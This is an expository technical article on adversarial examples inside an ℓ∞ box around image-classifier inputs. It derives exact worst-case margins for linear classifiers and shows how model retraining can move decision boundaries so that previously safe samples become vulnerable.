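# Adversarial examples inside an ℓ∞ box: when the box meets a decision boundary, and why retraining can make a safe sample vulnerable

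## The box, the decision boundary and what it means for a sample to be safe

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. For example, an image classifier may mislabel a photograph after every pixel value has changed by an amount too small to notice. Researchers have studied adversarial examples in neural networks since about 2013, mostly by looking for ways to attack or defend a single trained model. But the owners of deployed models retrain them on new data, switch to newer architectures or compress them to run on cheaper hardware, and each update slightly moves the border between the classes. As a result, a small alteration may push an input across the new border even though none could push it across the old one and both models classify the unaltered input correctly.

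### Scores, margins and the boundary

A classifier takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and computes a score for each class. (In a neural network these scores are the logits, the outputs of the last layer before any conversion into probabilities.) The prediction is the class with the highest score. Write $z_k(x)$ for the score of class $k$ and $y$ for the true class. The *logit margin* is the true class's score minus the best score among the others:

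$$m(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} z_k(x).$$

If a picture of a cat scores 4.1 for "cat", 3.6 for "dog" and 0.2 for "truck", its logit margin $m(x)$ is $4.1 - 3.6 = 0.5$. The prediction is correct if the margin is positive and wrong if it is negative. A tie, $m(x) = 0$, also counts as an error here, so that the statements below are exact. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs where $m(x) = 0$.

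Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) use the same definitions in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* and warn against the common mistake of confusing the logit margin with the distance from a sample to the boundary. The logit margin is a difference between outputs, while the distance is a length in input space, and a large value of one does not guarantee a large value of the other. For example, multiplying every score by ten makes the logit margin ten times larger without moving the boundary.

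### The box

Now let an attacker change every coordinate of $x$ by at most some amount ε. The largest absolute coordinate of a vector is its ℓ∞ norm, so this is a limit on the ℓ∞ norm of the change. The inputs within the attacker's reach form the *ε-box*:

$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' \in [0,1]^d : |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i\}.$$

With two features, the box is a square. For an image from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, the box has 3,072 dimensions. The usual ε for these images is 8/255, which is eight steps on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file, or about 0.031 on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness.

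The condition $x' \in [0,1]^d$ keeps every pixel between black (0) and white (1), so coordinate $i$ can range only from $\max(0, x_i - \varepsilon)$ to $\min(1, x_i + \varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, a mid-grey pixel at 128/255 has the full range, from 120/255 to 136/255, a width of 16/255. A pixel at 250/255 can go down to 242/255 but up only to 1, a width of 13/255, and a black pixel has half the full width. In a drawing made only of black and white pixels, every side of the box shrinks by half, so with 784 pixels (the size of a standard digit image) the clipped box has $2^{-784}$ of the volume of the unclipped one. Attack programs apply the same two limits while they search. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) describes an attack that pulls each pixel back into its ε-range after every step, and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019)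 gives the rule with both limits. Clipping can only help the defender, because a decision boundary does no harm if the part of the box it cuts off contains only impossible pixel values.

At a corner of the box, every coordinate has moved by the full ε, so the corner's Euclidean (ℓ2) distance from the original sample is $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. For an unclipped CIFAR-10 box, this distance is about 1.74, although no single pixel value has moved by more than about 0.031.

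### Three equivalent statements

A sample is *safe* against a model if the model correctly classifies every point in the sample's ε-box. The box includes the sample itself, so a safe sample is always classified correctly. This fits the convention in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), where an adversarial example is meaningful only if the model classifies the original image correctly.

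Two numbers describe how safe a sample is. The *worst-case margin* is the smallest logit margin anywhere in the box. The *boundary distance* is the smallest ε at which the box around a correctly classified sample touches the decision boundary (infinite if it never does). For a correctly classified sample and a classifier with continuous scores, these three statements are equivalent:

1. The sample is safe.
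2. Its worst-case margin is positive.
3. Its boundary distance is greater than ε.

The first two statements are equivalent almost by definition. A continuous function on a closed, bounded box attains its minimum, so the margin is positive everywhere in the box exactly when its minimum is positive. A safe sample has no boundary point in its box, because a boundary point is a tie, which counts as an error. It remains to show that a box containing an error also contains a boundary point, since the boundary separating the misclassified point from the sample could conceivably lie outside the box.

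It cannot, because the box is convex. Take the correct sample $x$ and a misclassified point $x'$ in its box, and walk along the straight segment between them:

$$p(t) = (1-t)\,x + t\,x', \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

Each coordinate of $p(t)$ differs from that of $x$ by $t\,|x'_i - x_i|$, which is at most ε. It also lies between two valid pixel values, so the whole segment stays inside the clipped box. The margin $m(p(t))$ is continuous in $t$, because the scores are continuous and a maximum of continuous functions is continuous. The margin is positive at $t = 0$ and at most zero at $t = 1$, so by the intermediate value theorem it equals zero somewhere on the segment. That point is in the box and on the decision boundary.

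The proof needs continuous scores. Linear classifiers and the usual neural networks have them, but decision trees do not. A tree's output jumps, so a path can go from a correctly classified point to a misclassified one without passing through a tie. For such models, one has to use the first statement directly. A smaller issue is that image files store only whole grey levels, while the box also contains the values in between. The boundary might cut off a small part of the box that contains no storable image. Safety in the continuous box is therefore a slightly stronger condition than safety against an attacker limited to 8-bit files.

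The two numbers correspond to two styles of attack, which *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) compares. One searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary, and so estimates the boundary distance. The other fixes ε and searches for the most damaging point within ε of the sample. Either number determines whether the sample is safe at a single ε, but the boundary distance is more informative because it determines this for every ε.

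*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing exactly what share of samples is safe is NP-hard even for single-layer neural networks, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. In practice, researchers run attacks. An attack that finds a misclassified point in the box proves that the sample is unsafe, but if it finds nothing, the sample may still be unsafe. Proving that the sample is safe requires a certificate, which is a mathematical proof about one model and one box.

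### How the box became the standard test

Research on attackers with a limited budget predates the ε-box. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues let an attacker move a malicious sample up to a maximum distance from its starting point, and searched within that distance for the version that looked most legitimate to the classifier. They wanted the distance to reflect the attacker's effort, so for malicious PDF files they counted the keywords that the attacker added. They allowed only additions because removing content tends to corrupt the file. This limits the sum of all the changes (the ℓ1 norm), so a single feature may take up the whole budget, which an ε-box forbids. Biggio and colleagues also remarked that a sample which only just crosses the boundary makes a poor attack, since the defender can undo it by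 slightly adjusting the decision threshold. A slight adjustment can also make a sample vulnerable if it was just out of the attacker's reach.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest Euclidean change that would give an image a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every sample they tried, on all the networks they studied. The paper calls this a "box-constrained" problem, but its box is the range of valid pixel values. It does not require each pixel to stay within ε of its original value.

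That limit comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy also gave a reason for it. An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond when every pixel changes by less than that. The argument is sound, but it covers only an ε of about 1/255. Their own experiments on handwritten digits used 0.25, which they justified by pointing out that nearly all the pixels in those images are either ink or blank paper. The 8/255 that later became customary for colour photographs needs a different justification. Croce and colleagues argue that the limit should be small enough that no change within it alters the true label. Their public leaderboard of robust models fixes ε at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and at 4/255 for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. In the 2021 version, the leading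 CIFAR-10 model classified 92.23% of unaltered test images correctly, and 66.56% when attacks could search the box.

This shape won out over others partly because it is convenient. The limits on different pixels are independent, so an attack can enforce them one coordinate at a time, and a single number sets the limit for every pixel. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) adopted the box as a natural notion of a small change, while calling for more comprehensive measures of perceptual similarity. Its method of training on worst-case inputs became a standard defence. Attacks also need some limit. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack, and that the norm serves as a proxy for "still the same picture". They call robustness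 within such limits a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still lists ℓ∞ among the common limits.

The box describes real attackers poorly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system whose attackers would need their changes to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. Spammers, for example, compose their images from scratch, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. The box is also too strict in one respect. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but for most images it is a large change in any of the usual ℓp norms and falls outside the box. In another respect the box may be too generous, because *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable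 Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple detectors catch nearly all attacks made with the full 8/255.

Croce and colleagues accept that robustness to small changes of this kind is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general. This simplification matters less when comparing an old model with a new one, because the same box applies to both. But the number of samples that become unsafe in this sense is not the number a real attacker would exploit.

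### One sample, one box, two boundaries

*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) shows a sample at the centre of a square. The old model's decision boundary passes some distance outside the square. The new model's boundary runs a little closer to the sample and cuts off one corner. Both models still label the sample correctly, but the points in that corner are now adversarial examples for the new model.

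In an invented example, the sample is at (0.5, 0.5), ε = 0.1, and the old model's logit margin is $1.3 - x_1 - x_2$. The margin is 0.3 at the sample and 0.1 at the worst point of the box, the corner (0.6, 0.6), so the sample is safe. An update changes the margin to $1.15 - x_1 - x_2$. The margin is now 0.15 at the sample but −0.05 at the corner, so the sample is vulnerable. Its ℓ∞ distance to the boundary has fallen from 0.15 to 0.075. The boundary cuts off a triangle with about 3% of the square's area, so random noise inside the box would usually miss it, but an attacker who knows the model would target it directly. The shape of the box also matters, because the new boundary is about 0.106 away in Euclidean distance and a circle of radius 0.1 around the sample would not reach it.

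An ordinary accuracy test cannot detect this change, because it looks only at the centre of the square. What such a test can detect, if someone compares the two models sample by sample, is a *negative flip*: an unaltered sample that the old model classified correctly and the new one misclassifies. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate over $N$ test samples as

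$$\mathrm{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y^{\text{old}}(x_j) = y_j \ \text{and}\ \hat y^{\text{new}}(x_j) \neq y_j\big],$$

where $\hat y$ is a model's prediction and the bracket counts 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Samples that go from wrong to right are positive flips, and the change in the error rate is the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate. A constant average can therefore hide a good deal of traffic in both directions, and even two trainings of the same network from different random starting points, equal in accuracy, disagree on many samples.

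Angioni and colleagues carried the idea over to attacks. A *robustness negative flip* is a sample for which an attack finds no adversarial example against the old model and does find one against the new model:

$$\mathrm{RNFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y^{\text{old}}(x'_j) = y_j \ \text{and}\ \hat y^{\text{new}}(x''_j) \neq y_j\big].$$

Here $x'_j$ is the worst point the attack found in the box of $x_j$ against the old model, and $x''_j$ is the worst it found against the new one. The attack starts afresh on each model because reusing the old model's points would instead measure how well they transfer. In the example above, reusing the old point would work because the two boundaries are parallel and (0.6, 0.6) is the worst corner for both models. If the new boundary had cut off only a different corner, reusing the old point would have missed the adversarial examples there.

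A sample can be both a negative flip and a robustness negative flip. This happens when the old model classified the whole box correctly and the new model misclassifies even the unaltered sample, which Angioni and colleagues found to be rare. A sample that the old model classified correctly but that was already open to attack is a negative flip only if the new model misclassifies it unaltered. When the new boundary cuts off a corner of a previously safe box but the sample itself is still classified correctly, the sample is only a robustness negative flip.

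The second rate, unlike the first, also depends on the quality of the attack. If the attack misses an adversarial example against the old model, a sample that was never safe may be counted as one that the update made vulnerable. If it misses one against the new model, a sample that the update did make vulnerable is left out. Angioni and colleagues consider the rate reliable when the attacks are state-of-the-art and carefully run, but even then, failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that a sample is safe.

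## Exact theory for linear classifiers

For a linear classifier, a few lines of algebra give the worst point in an ε-box, the worst-case margin and the distance to the decision boundary, whereas a search may miss the worst point. Given the old and new weights, we can therefore calculate exactly how an update changes these quantities for any sample.

A linear classifier with two classes needs only one score,

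$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_i + b,$$

where the weight $w_i$ sets how strongly input $i$ counts and $b$ is a constant. Let a positive score mean the true class, so that $s(x)$ is the logit margin. (For a sample of the other class, reverse the signs of $w$ and $b$.)

### The worst corner

Leave clipping aside for a moment and let the attacker add a change $\delta$ with $|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$ for every $i$. The score becomes $s(x) + \sum_i w_i\delta_i$. Each term of the sum involves one coordinate, and the limits on the coordinates are independent, so the attacker can minimise the terms one by one. The smallest value of $w_i\delta_i$ is $-\varepsilon|w_i|$, which the attacker gets by moving input $i$ the full ε against the sign of its weight. Adding up gives

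$$\min_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} s(x') = s(x) - \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = s(x) - \varepsilon\|w\|_1.$$

The worst point, $x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, is a corner of the box. (If some weight is zero, that coordinate makes no difference and a whole edge or face ties with the corner.) The sample is safe exactly when $s(x) > \varepsilon\|w\|_1$, and the boundary distance of a correctly classified sample is

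$$\frac{s(x)}{\|w\|_1}.$$

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves the same formula geometrically. When a cube around $x$ grows until it first touches the flat boundary, the contact always includes a corner, and the signs of the weights determine which one.

The ℓ1 norm appears because the box lets the attacker change every input by the full ε at once, so every weight counts in full. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general rule that a change with ℓp norm at most ε can lower the margin by up to ε times the ℓq norm of the weights, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. Under a Euclidean limit, the largest reduction is therefore $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, and the worst change runs parallel to $w$. An attacker with a limit on the total size of all changes, like the one who adds keywords to a PDF file, does best by changing only the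 input whose weight is largest in magnitude, which lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_\infty$.

With more than two classes, the true class $y$ has a separate flat boundary with each rival $k$, and the nearest one decides. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, give the distance as

$$\min_{k \neq y} \frac{z_y(x) - z_k(x)}{\|w_y - w_k\|_1}.$$

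The class with the nearest decision boundary is not always the one with the second-highest score. If a class trails the top score by 0.5 and its weight difference has ℓ1 norm 4, its boundary is 0.5/4 = 0.125 away in ℓ∞ distance. A class that trails by 0.6 with norm 8 has a closer boundary, at 0.6/8 = 0.075.

The formula also covers a classifier that compresses its input with a fixed linear map $W$ and then applies weights $u$ to the result. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) gives the condition for safety as a margin greater than $\varepsilon\|W^\top u\|_1$. The effective weights on the original input are therefore $W^\top u$, so replacing $W$ moves the boundary even if $u$ stays the same.

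### What clipping changes

With clipping, an input with a positive weight can fall by at most $\min(\varepsilon, x_i)$ and one with a negative weight can rise by at most $\min(\varepsilon, 1 - x_i)$. The minimum over the clipped box is

$$s(x) - \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i \min(\varepsilon, x_i) - \sum_{w_i < 0} |w_i| \min(\varepsilon, 1 - x_i).$$

After the box is clipped, the worst point is still one of its corners. The attacker can't use a black pixel with a positive weight, because the attack would need to darken it and it is already black.

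The boundary distance is no longer a single fraction. As ε grows, pixels reach black or white one after another and stop contributing, so the worst score is piecewise linear in ε and falls more slowly after each pixel stops. Hein and Andriushchenko find the ε at which the score reaches zero by sorting the pixels by the ε at which each reaches its limit, which takes $O(d \log d)$ steps. If every pixel that can lower the score reaches its limit before the score reaches zero, no valid image crosses the boundary and the distance is infinite.

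### Two weights, worked in full

Put a sample at (0.5, 0.5) and let ε = 0.1. The old model's score is $3x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$ and the new model's is $3x_1 + 3x_2 - 2.5$. Both give the sample a score of 0.5, because the lower constant in the new model exactly offsets the larger second weight. The scores at the four corners of the box are:

| Corner | Old model, w = (3, 1) | New model, w = (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
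| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The formula gives the values in the last row, $0.5 - 0.1 \times 4 = 0.1$ and $0.5 - 0.1 \times 6 = -0.1$. The sample was safe and is now vulnerable, although its score has not changed. Its boundary distance has fallen from 0.5/4 = 0.125 to 0.5/6 ≈ 0.083. The new boundary cuts off a triangle covering about 1.4% of the box's area.

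The verdict depends on the norm:

| Limit on the change | Norm of the weights, old → new | Boundary distance, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (the box) | ℓ1: 4 → 6 | 0.125 → 0.083 |
| ℓ2 (Euclidean) | ℓ2: 3.16 → 4.24 | 0.158 → 0.118 |
| ℓ1 (sum of changes) | ℓ∞: 3 → 3 | 0.167 → 0.167 |

A Euclidean ball of radius 0.1 stays on the correct side of the boundary under both models. The update makes no difference to an attacker limited by the sum of absolute changes, since the largest weight is still 3.

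Clipping would have kept this sample safe if it had been at $x_1 = 0.04$, with the same score of 0.5 and $x_2$ far enough from 0 to avoid clipping. The first input could then fall by only 0.04, so the new model's worst score would be $0.5 - 3 \times 0.04 - 3 \times 0.1 = 0.08$. The boundary distance would be about 0.127 instead of 0.083.

The new model works on a larger scale, so a score of 0.5 means a smaller ℓ∞ distance to the boundary than it did in the old model. Dividing the new score by 1.5 puts the two models on the same scale without moving the boundary. The weights become (2, 2), whose ℓ1 norm is 4 as in the old model, and the score of 0.5 becomes 0.33.

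The direction of the weights also matters. Suppose a sample's score stays at 0.6 while the weights change from (5, 0) to (3, 4). The Euclidean norm is still 5, so the boundary turns while its Euclidean distance from the sample remains 0.12. But the ℓ1 norm rises from 5 to 7, so the worst score in a box with ε = 0.1 drops from 0.1 to −0.1. The boundary, which was parallel to a side of the box, now cuts across a corner.

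### When a safe sample stays safe

Write $s'$ and $w'$ for the new model and $\Delta w = w' - w$ for the change in the weights. Let $M = s(x) - \varepsilon\|w\|_1$ be the old worst-case margin and $D = s(x) - s'(x)$ the drop in the sample's own score. At the point $x + \delta$ the new score is lower than the old one by

$$s(x+\delta) - s'(x+\delta) = D - \Delta w \cdot \delta.$$

This difference is itself linear in δ, so the corner argument applies to it too: the largest drop anywhere in the box is $D + \varepsilon\|\Delta w\|_1$. The old score was at least $M$ everywhere in the box. A safe sample therefore stays safe if

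$$M > D + \varepsilon\|\Delta w\|_1.$$

In the two-weight example, $M = 0.1$, $D = 0$ and $\Delta w = (0, 2)$, so the right-hand side is 0.2 and the condition fails. The condition still suffices with clipping, as long as $M$ is the minimum over the clipped box, because clipping leaves the attacker less room than the term $\varepsilon\|\Delta w\|_1$ allows for.

Failing the condition does not prove that the sample has become vulnerable. The exact new worst-case margin, without clipping, is

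$$M' = M - D - \varepsilon\left(\|w'\|_1 - \|w\|_1\right),$$

and the ℓ1 norm may grow by much less than $\|\Delta w\|_1$, or shrink. Going back from (3, 3) to (3, 1) also has $\|\Delta w\|_1 = 2$, yet it makes the sample safer. The two expressions agree when the update pushes no weight towards zero. In that case the old model's worst corner is also the corner where the update does most damage. Someone who knows only $M$, $D$ and $\|\Delta w\|_1$ has to allow for this case, so no weaker condition on those three numbers would do.

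*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) describes a mechanism by which an update could enlarge a linear classifier's weights and leave the scores of real samples unchanged. If the boundary tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary, accuracy hardly changes, but the boundary can come arbitrarily close to the samples. The extreme case is a pixel that is black in every image. The model can put any weight on that pixel without changing the score of any test image, and an attacker can then brighten it by ε. The sign of the weight determines which class's samples this harms.

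In experiments with support vector machines, a standard type of linear classifier, Tanay and Griffin found that regularisation (a penalty on large weights during training) controlled the effect. With very little regularisation, the boundary tilted to fit the training data and strong adversarial examples appeared. Retraining with a weaker penalty could therefore make safe samples vulnerable without lowering accuracy.

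A training objective can also penalize the ℓ1 norm of the weights directly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, on the worst corner of each box, which is equivalent to replacing $s(x)$ with $s(x) - \varepsilon\|w\|_1$ in the loss. The effect of this penalty fades once the worst-case margin is large enough, whereas an ordinary ℓ1 penalty keeps pushing the weights toward zero however large the margin is.

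### The effect of dimension

Now take a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, and let every weight grow in magnitude by 0.01 while the constant $b$ shifts to keep the image's own score fixed. Then $\|\Delta w\|_1 = 3072 \times 0.01 = 30.72$, and the worst score falls by

$$\frac{8}{255} \times 30.72 \approx 0.96.$$

Random noise from the same box does almost nothing. If each coordinate of the noise is uniform between −ε and ε, its variance is $\varepsilon^2/3$, and the contributions of different pixels partly cancel. The extra variation that the weight change causes in the score has standard deviation

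$$\frac{\varepsilon\|\Delta w\|_2}{\sqrt 3} = \frac{8}{255} \times \frac{0.01\sqrt{3072}}{\sqrt 3} \approx 0.010.$$

The attacker's effect is $\sqrt{3d} = 96$ times as large, and this factor grows with the number of inputs, $d$. Someone who tested the updated model on noisy copies of the image would see almost no difference.

Franceschi and colleagues proved a general version. For a linear classifier, the box has to grow to roughly $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$ times the boundary distance before a small fixed share of the random points in it are misclassified. This ratio is 1 if only one input has nonzero weight, and about $0.8\sqrt d$ for weights in a random direction. The prediction closely matched their results for a linear classifier that separated the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using 1,000 test images and a share of 1.5%.

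An attacker who can optimise in only some directions can still do better than random noise. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, restricted the attacker to $m$ randomly chosen directions out of $d$ and measured the change by its Euclidean length. For linear classifiers, the required length is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the distance to the boundary. With 1% of the directions, or about 31 for a CIFAR-10 image, the change has to be only about ten times as long as the shortest unrestricted one.

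The figure of 0.96 assumes that a change of 0.01 per weight is small and that all the weights grow in magnitude. If the weights have variance $1/d$, a common choice at the start of training, their typical size here is about 0.018, so changing each by 0.01 is a large update. If each weight instead moves up or down by 0.01 at random and none changes sign, the increases and decreases in magnitude mostly cancel, and the term $\varepsilon(\|w'\|_1 - \|w\|_1)$ has a standard deviation of only about 0.017. The same random update would shift the score of a uniformly mid-grey image by about 0.28, which an ordinary test can detect. A large hidden loss requires an update that systematically increases the weights' magnitudes.

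### What this says about the linear account of adversarial examples

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same sum to explain adversarial examples. If $n$ weights have average magnitude $m$, the worst corner shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$, so many tiny changes add up to a large one. They argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, not because they are extremely nonlinear, as others had suspected. Their fast gradient sign method attacks a network by treating it as linear around the sample and moving the sample to the corner that would be worst under that approximation.

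For logistic regression, this one step is exact. At ε = 0.25, it raised such a model's error on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on digits with random noise from the box added, and the results fit the calculation about noise. These networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of the adversarial examples, about as many as a network trained without noise (89.4%). Training on adversarial examples reduced this error rate to 17.9%.

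The account may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. The worst corner depends only on the signs of the weights, so two linear models whose weights have the same signs have the same worst corner, as the old and new models do in the two-weight example.

The step from "the shift grows with dimension" to "high-dimensional models are vulnerable" is weaker. Tanay and Griffin objected that the score also grows with dimension if the weights and pixel values keep their distribution, so the ratio of shift to score stays constant. To test this, they enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which gave about fifty times as many inputs, added a little noise and trained a linear classifier on each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Getting 99% of the digits misclassified took a Euclidean change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large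 ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel (root mean square) in both cases.

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues corrected the rate at which the worst-case shift grows with the number of inputs $d$. The usual initialisation keeps the variance of the output constant, so typical weights shrink like $1/\sqrt d$ and the worst-case shift grows like $\sqrt d$. They proved that the same rate holds for many deep networks at the start of training.

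The two results are compatible because the distance to the boundary depends on the ratio $s(x)/\|w\|_1$. Enlarging a digit copies its evidence into the new pixels, and the copies add up in the score just as the attacker's changes do, so the ratio stays the same. If the pixels' contributions to the score largely cancel, the score grows more slowly than $\|w\|_1$ and the distance shrinks. Real photographs seem closer to the second case, at least for neural networks. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) compared the same pictures at several resolutions and found that adversarial examples, with changes measured by Euclidean length, became steadily easier to make as the resolution rose. They did not establish whether the data or the networks are responsible.

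High dimension does not necessarily make a linear model vulnerable either. Tanay and Griffin made images of 100 × 100 pixels whose left half was noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. Their classifier learned weights near zero on the left and near one on the right. By the distance formula, every sample is about 0.5 from the boundary, despite the 10,000 inputs. An image at the boundary has a grey right half, so a person could not classify it either.

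*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) compares the model with a second linear classifier that represents the truth, and calls an attack consistent only if it leaves the true classifier's score unchanged. A consistent attack must therefore move the input at right angles to the true weights. If the model's weights point in the same direction as the true ones, as in the example of the black-and-white images, no such move changes the model's score. So by this definition, an update that enlarges the weights along the true direction creates no new consistent attacks.

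The sum over coordinates therefore explains how imperceptible changes can add up and why noise fails to produce changes that do, but it does not predict which classifiers are vulnerable. The question is still open for networks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) lists local linearity as one of several competing explanations and proposes another, based on how much of the input space a network confidently assigns to each class.

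### One ranking for every norm

Without clipping, a linear model ranks samples by distance from the boundary in the same order under the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, which also makes it a misleading guide to nonlinear models. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) point out in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* that all three distances have the same numerator, $|s(x)|$. The denominator is a norm of the weights, which depends on the distance used but not on the sample.

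This fails for a curved boundary even in two dimensions. Göpfert and colleagues used the parabola $x_2 = x_1^2$. A sample at (0, −1), directly below the parabola's lowest point, where the boundary is horizontal, is at distance 1 in both the Euclidean and the ℓ∞ norm. A second sample at about (1.28, −0.53) lies opposite the point (0.5, 0.25), where the curve rises at 45 degrees. Its Euclidean distance is 1.1, but its ℓ∞ distance is only 0.78 because the nearest part of the boundary lies in the direction of a corner of its box. The second sample is therefore farther from the boundary than the first in the Euclidean norm but nearer in the ℓ∞ norm. At ε = 0.9, only the second sample's box contains adversarial examples, while among Euclidean balls of radius 1.05, only the first sample's ball does.

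An update to a linear model affects all samples with the same old and new scores in the same way, because the change in the ℓ1 norm of the weights is the same for the whole dataset. Networks have curved boundaries, though often only slightly curved near the data. The angle of a curved boundary differs from sample to sample, so one update can turn it towards the corner of one box and away from the corner of another. A linear score also cannot level off near the samples, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, whereas a network's score can in principle be almost constant around each training point and change only in between.

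When the decision boundary is curved, making a model more robust in the ℓ∞ norm can make it less robust in the Euclidean norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, consider two classes that lie on concentric spheres. The boundary that stays as far as possible from both in Euclidean distance is the sphere halfway between them. The best boundary for the ℓ∞ norm is a different surface, and in high dimension $d$ most of it lies close to the inner sphere. Its smallest Euclidean distance from the inner class shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$. An update that moves a model from the first boundary to the second would increase the smallest ℓ∞ distance from any sample to the boundary, but it would also make some previously safe samples vulnerable to Euclidean attacks.

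## Measurements of the boundary around inputs to neural networks

Close to any one input, a neural network's scores usually change almost linearly, even though the network has no single weight vector. The distance formula for linear classifiers therefore gives an estimate of the distance from that input to the boundary, and many attacks search for the boundary by repeating this estimate at each step.

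### The linear formula, one input at a time

Let $\nabla m(x)$ be the gradient of the logit margin, which lists how fast the margin changes as each input value rises. For a small change $\delta$ the margin is about $m(x) + \nabla m(x)\cdot\delta$. The gradient takes the place of the weights, and the estimated boundary distance is

$$\frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla m(x)\|_1}.$$

With several classes, the measure to use is the smallest value of $(z_y - z_k)/\|\nabla z_y - \nabla z_k\|_1$ over all rival classes $k$, as with linear classifiers.

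The estimate is sometimes exact for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. These networks are linear within each of many small regions of the input space. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) shows that if the estimate is no larger than the distance from $x$ to the edge of its region, it equals the true distance to the boundary. If the estimate is larger, we know only that the boundary is at least as far away as the edge.

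A one-dimensional example shows how much can go wrong beyond the edge. Suppose the margin after a change of size $t$ is

$$m(t) = 0.5 - t - 50\max(0,\, t - 0.01).$$

At the sample, the margin is 0.5 and its slope is −1, so the estimated distance is 0.5. But the slope steepens to −51 at $t = 0.01$, and the margin reaches zero at about 0.02, inside a box with $\varepsilon = 8/255 \approx 0.031$. The estimate can also be too small. If the margin starts at 0.5 with slope −20 and the slope flattens to −1 after 0.01, the estimate is 0.025 and the true distance is 0.31.

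In two or more dimensions, the boundary can bend into a corner of the box. For example, if the margin is $m(\delta) = 0.5 - 100\,\delta_1\delta_2$, its gradient at the sample is zero, so the estimate is infinite, and changing either input alone leaves the margin at 0.5. Yet with ε = 0.1, the margin at the corner (0.1, 0.1) is −0.5. The boundary cuts off two opposite corners, which together make up about 8% of the box, and its ℓ∞ distance from the sample is 0.071.

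For a smooth network, a limit on how far the margin can depart from the straight line turns the estimate into a guarantee. *Evidence, Calibration, and Stability* (2026), a statistics paper, proves this for a weighted Euclidean norm, and the argument carries over to the box. Write $G$ for $\|\nabla m(x)\|_1$ and suppose the departure is at most $\tfrac{K}{2}r^2$ whenever no input changes by more than $r$. Then the margin within that range is at least $m(x) - Gr - \tfrac{K}{2}r^2$, which stays positive for every $r$ below

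$$\frac{\sqrt{G^2 + 2K\,m(x)} - G}{K}.$$

With a margin of 0.5 and $G = 10$, the linear estimate is 0.05. If $K$ is 600, the guaranteed distance is only 0.027, less than 8/255. *Neural Expansion* (2026) gives a similar bound for a single direction, but subtracts the linearisation error from the margin before dividing. For a real network, it is hard to find a $K$ that holds throughout the box and is small enough to be useful.

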